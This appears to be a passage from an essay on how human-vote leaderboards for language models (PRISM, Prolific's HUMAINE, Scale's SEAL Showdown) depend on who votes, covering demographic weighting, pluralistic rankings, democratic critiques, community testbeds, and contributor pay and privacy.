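The models are now obsolete, but their changes in rank still show how much the choice of voters can matter. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Palm-2 ranked four places lower in the US. These figures probably overstate the typical difference between regions, because Kirk and colleagues highlighted the largest rises and falls, some of which were probably partly due to chance. When they drew random groups of 100 participants, the rankings varied considerably even though the groups did not differ systematically.

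The researchers also simulated small panels choosing a model for everyone. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then checked how the wider sample had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose poorly. In the US sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than panels of 100 people drawn from all of it. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample but worse for participants who were not white, so the overall average alone would have favoured the all-white panels.

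No model was most people's first choice. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared with three others, it had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite, compared with 25% if participants had chosen at random.

PRISM covers many countries but includes only people who speak English, so it could not have revealed the Swahili fault. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which prevented long answers from winning because of their length but made the conversations less like ordinary use.

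### Two commercial panels

Prolific, which recruits people for paid research, and Scale AI have since built leaderboards from the votes of people whose backgrounds they know. Both companies sell human evaluation to the industry, so they have a commercial interest in persuading developers that anonymous votes are not enough.

Prolific launched its leaderboard, HUMAINE, with 27 models and more than 20,000 participants from the US and the UK. It set recruitment targets for 22 groups: six by age and country, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. They then compared the models on four qualities and chose an overall winner.

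Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how Prolific, where all three work, turns these votes into a ranking. Each model has a baseline score and an adjustment for each group, which is positive if the group likes the model more than other groups do. The score for the whole population is

baseline + 0.58 × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

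where each average uses the groups' shares in the census as weights. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 among people aged 18 to 34, zero in the middle group and −0.3 among people over 55. Ties aside, it would win 59% of young people's votes against a rival with the same baseline and no adjustments, but only 41% of older people's. If the three groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the average adjustment is −0.03 and the model's expected share is 49%. The weighted score describes the population correctly, but it makes two models look interchangeable when the young and the old disagree about them.

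Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came second among 18-to-34-year-olds in the UK and tenth among people over 55. Some of this is noise, because with 28 models in the paper's version, each appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. Prolific says the differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

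The method still can't fully represent a preference found only among, say, older Hispanic voters, because it adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. Prolific's participants have also chosen to do online studies for money. Census weights can give people over 55 the right total influence, but those who sign up are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age.

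Scale's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, opened in September 2025. Its voters are contributors on Scale's Outlier platform who use a chat app with free access to many companies' models. The app occasionally offers to show two unlabelled answers to a message, one from the model the person is using and one from another model. The person can decline before seeing either answer.

Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, calls the results "representative rankings from a global user base". The users come from more than 100 countries, but according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have a college degree or are studying for one. The ranking adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of the answers, but the report describes no weighting by age, education or country. The ranking therefore represents Scale's users,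 who differ greatly from the world's population.

Gu reports how preferences vary by region, language and age, but gives only rankings. The differences are hard to interpret because Scale, like Arena, lets models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, and smaller groups have wider intervals, so they tend to produce more ties. We can use the scores and intervals Scale published that month to calculate which companies' models would tie for first place on each continent if everyone had the same preferences, each continent's share of votes matched its share of users, and Scale used the same ranking rule for every group.

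| Continent | Share of users | Expected in first place if preferences were identical | First place reported by Gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| North America | 25.0% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Europe | 20.4% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT |
| South America | 11.6% | ChatGPT, Claude | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Africa | 8.6% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |
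| Oceania | 2.1% | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini |

Only Europe's ranks differ from what we would expect if people on every continent had the same preferences. Gu writes that Gemini "pulls ahead" to join the leaders in Africa and Oceania, but this could be because Scale has fewer votes from there. People on different continents may still have different preferences, but ranks alone can't show it. Scale would have to publish each group's scores with their intervals.

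The two leaderboards also disagreed about the best model. Showdown put GPT-5 Chat first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, but Gemini was first on Showdown too before Scale AI adjusted for style and speed. So at least part of the disagreement comes from Scale AI's decision to discount some of its voters' reasons for choosing Gemini, such as its longer answers.

Prolific has released its data, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) has used it to study conflicts between ethnic and political groups. Scale, by contrast, promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings, so that developers can't tune their models to them. Outsiders therefore can't check the rankings, even though Scale has a possible conflict of interest. According to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick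 was one of the models Scale ranked. Maverick tied for last, so there is no sign that the investment helped it.

### More than one ranking

Reweighting can make a single ranking reflect the population more accurately, but it doesn't remove disagreement between users. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A to B and B to C, while the other 40% have the opposite order. A single ranking puts A first, B second and C third. B comes second although it is nobody's favourite, and C comes last although it is the favourite of 40% of users. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a ranking based on one quality score can systematically misrepresent such users. They look for rankings in which no large group would prefer the same lower-placed model to every model at the top. In this example, putting C second would place every user's favourite in the top two.

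This helps a user who is willing to try several models, but a hospital that has to buy one must still decide whose preferences matter most. The hospital would learn more from separate results for its doctors and its patients.

### Votes and democracy

Organisers of crowdsourced projects often say they are democratising AI. In 2024, sarin and Bao objected in *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* that these projects mainly let people rate or rank answers, because companies can easily use ratings to improve their models. On Arena, people write their own prompts, so they choose the subject. But the site decides what to ask them about the answers, and the companies decide what to do with the results. Voters compare two answers, so they can't say, for example, that neither model should be advising on a disability claim.

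Voters also cannot persuade one another. In many theories of democracy, people discuss a question before they vote, and in others, protest and refusal are just as important. A site that only adds up private choices leaves out all of these.

Their other objection is that companies get valuable work from the public and give contributors almost no control over what that work produces. A model that understands a group better could even be used against that group, for example in workplace surveillance. As sarin and Bao acknowledge, the two objections conflict, because discussion would give people more influence but also add to their unpaid work. They do not commit to one theory of democracy, which they admit limits how specific their proposals can be.

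In the position paper *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) suggest working with groups that already know how to settle disagreements, such as Wikipedia's editors or the members of a forum. The paper does not report an experiment. Researchers would start from the rules and guides a community has already written, so that members don't have to explain everything from scratch. Members would then discuss the model's output where they normally make decisions. As their views changed, they would revise their own guides, and the revised guides would be useful to them even if the researchers left.

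In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, volunteers map obstacles on pavements with the help of an AI program. Some of them keep changing the program's severity ratings for uneven surfaces. When researchers ask why, they learn that the severity depends on which mobility aid a person uses, so the program needs several ratings instead of one. A majority vote would have treated the minority's ratings as errors. In a real community, however, a discussion about the ratings might have ended in an argument or attracted only the most active members.

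Zent and colleagues accept that many communities would be unsuitable, that quieter members can go unheard in discussions, and that open discussions can attract people who want to sabotage the results. Communities must also be free to refuse to take part.

Supporters of central testing reasonably object to both papers that people can compare models only on the same test. If a farming forum gives one model 80% on its own criteria and a nurses' forum gives another 70% on theirs, nobody can tell which model is better by either set of criteria. Zent and colleagues concede that local projects will produce unfamiliar benchmarks and results that are hard to reconcile.

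But each community could write its own questions and criteria, as groups do on Weval, and a central organisation could run every model on all of them under the same conditions. Models could then be compared on the farmers' test and on the nurses' test. The organisation would have to choose weights only if it combined the results into one score, and it could publish those weights so that others could change them. People who want a say in whether a company deploys the model at all would not get it from a better test.

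### Pay, privacy and what contributors get back

PRISM and HUMAINE both paid participants £9 an hour. PRISM took 70 minutes on average, so each person earned about £10.50, while one HUMAINE task took about 15 minutes and paid £2.25. Scale does not pay for votes. Gu, a product manager there, told Bloomberg that participation is "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors see it as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). They get free access to models that would typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. That may be a fair exchange for an occasional vote, but it adds to self-selection by attracting people who already want to use several chatbots.

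Pay also affects who can take part. Someone with two jobs is less likely to spend an unpaid hour on a detailed report, however serious the fault they found. But payment can attract people who care only about finishing quickly. HUMAINE used an AI monitor to warn participants who made little effort, and removed those who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants.

Privacy is harder to protect when a project records who its contributors are. PRISM links each conversation to a profile that includes age, religion, ethnicity and a short description of the person's values. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for identifying details and forbade users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge some risk remains. A reader who recognises an unusual combination of traits could learn what that person said about abortion or their marriage.

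Scale AI reduces this risk by automatically removing personal details and reporting only on groups of at least 100 users. This protects people in small groups but can also hide faults that affect them. If only 50 of 5,000 users write in a particular language, Scale's rule prevents it from publishing a result for them. Scale could recruit more users who write in that language, or ask the 50 whether they would let it publish a less precise result.

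Contributors may never learn what came of their work. Anyone can read the PRISM and HUMAINE results, but a public dataset is of little use to a participant who only wants to know whether a chatbot gives people like them worse advice. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin" because the people whose feedback improves AI models don't usually share in the profits. Zent and colleagues say that participation is work and that researchers should pay for it when appropriate. They also propose rewarding community members who use the findings to improve their shared guides.

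Some communities have begun to set their own rules for researchers. In 2025, researchers ran an unauthorised experiment with AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. The forum has since published research guidelines that cover data collection and privacy. Before using the forum as an example in their paper, Zent and colleagues explained their aims to its moderators and showed them their hypothetical cases.
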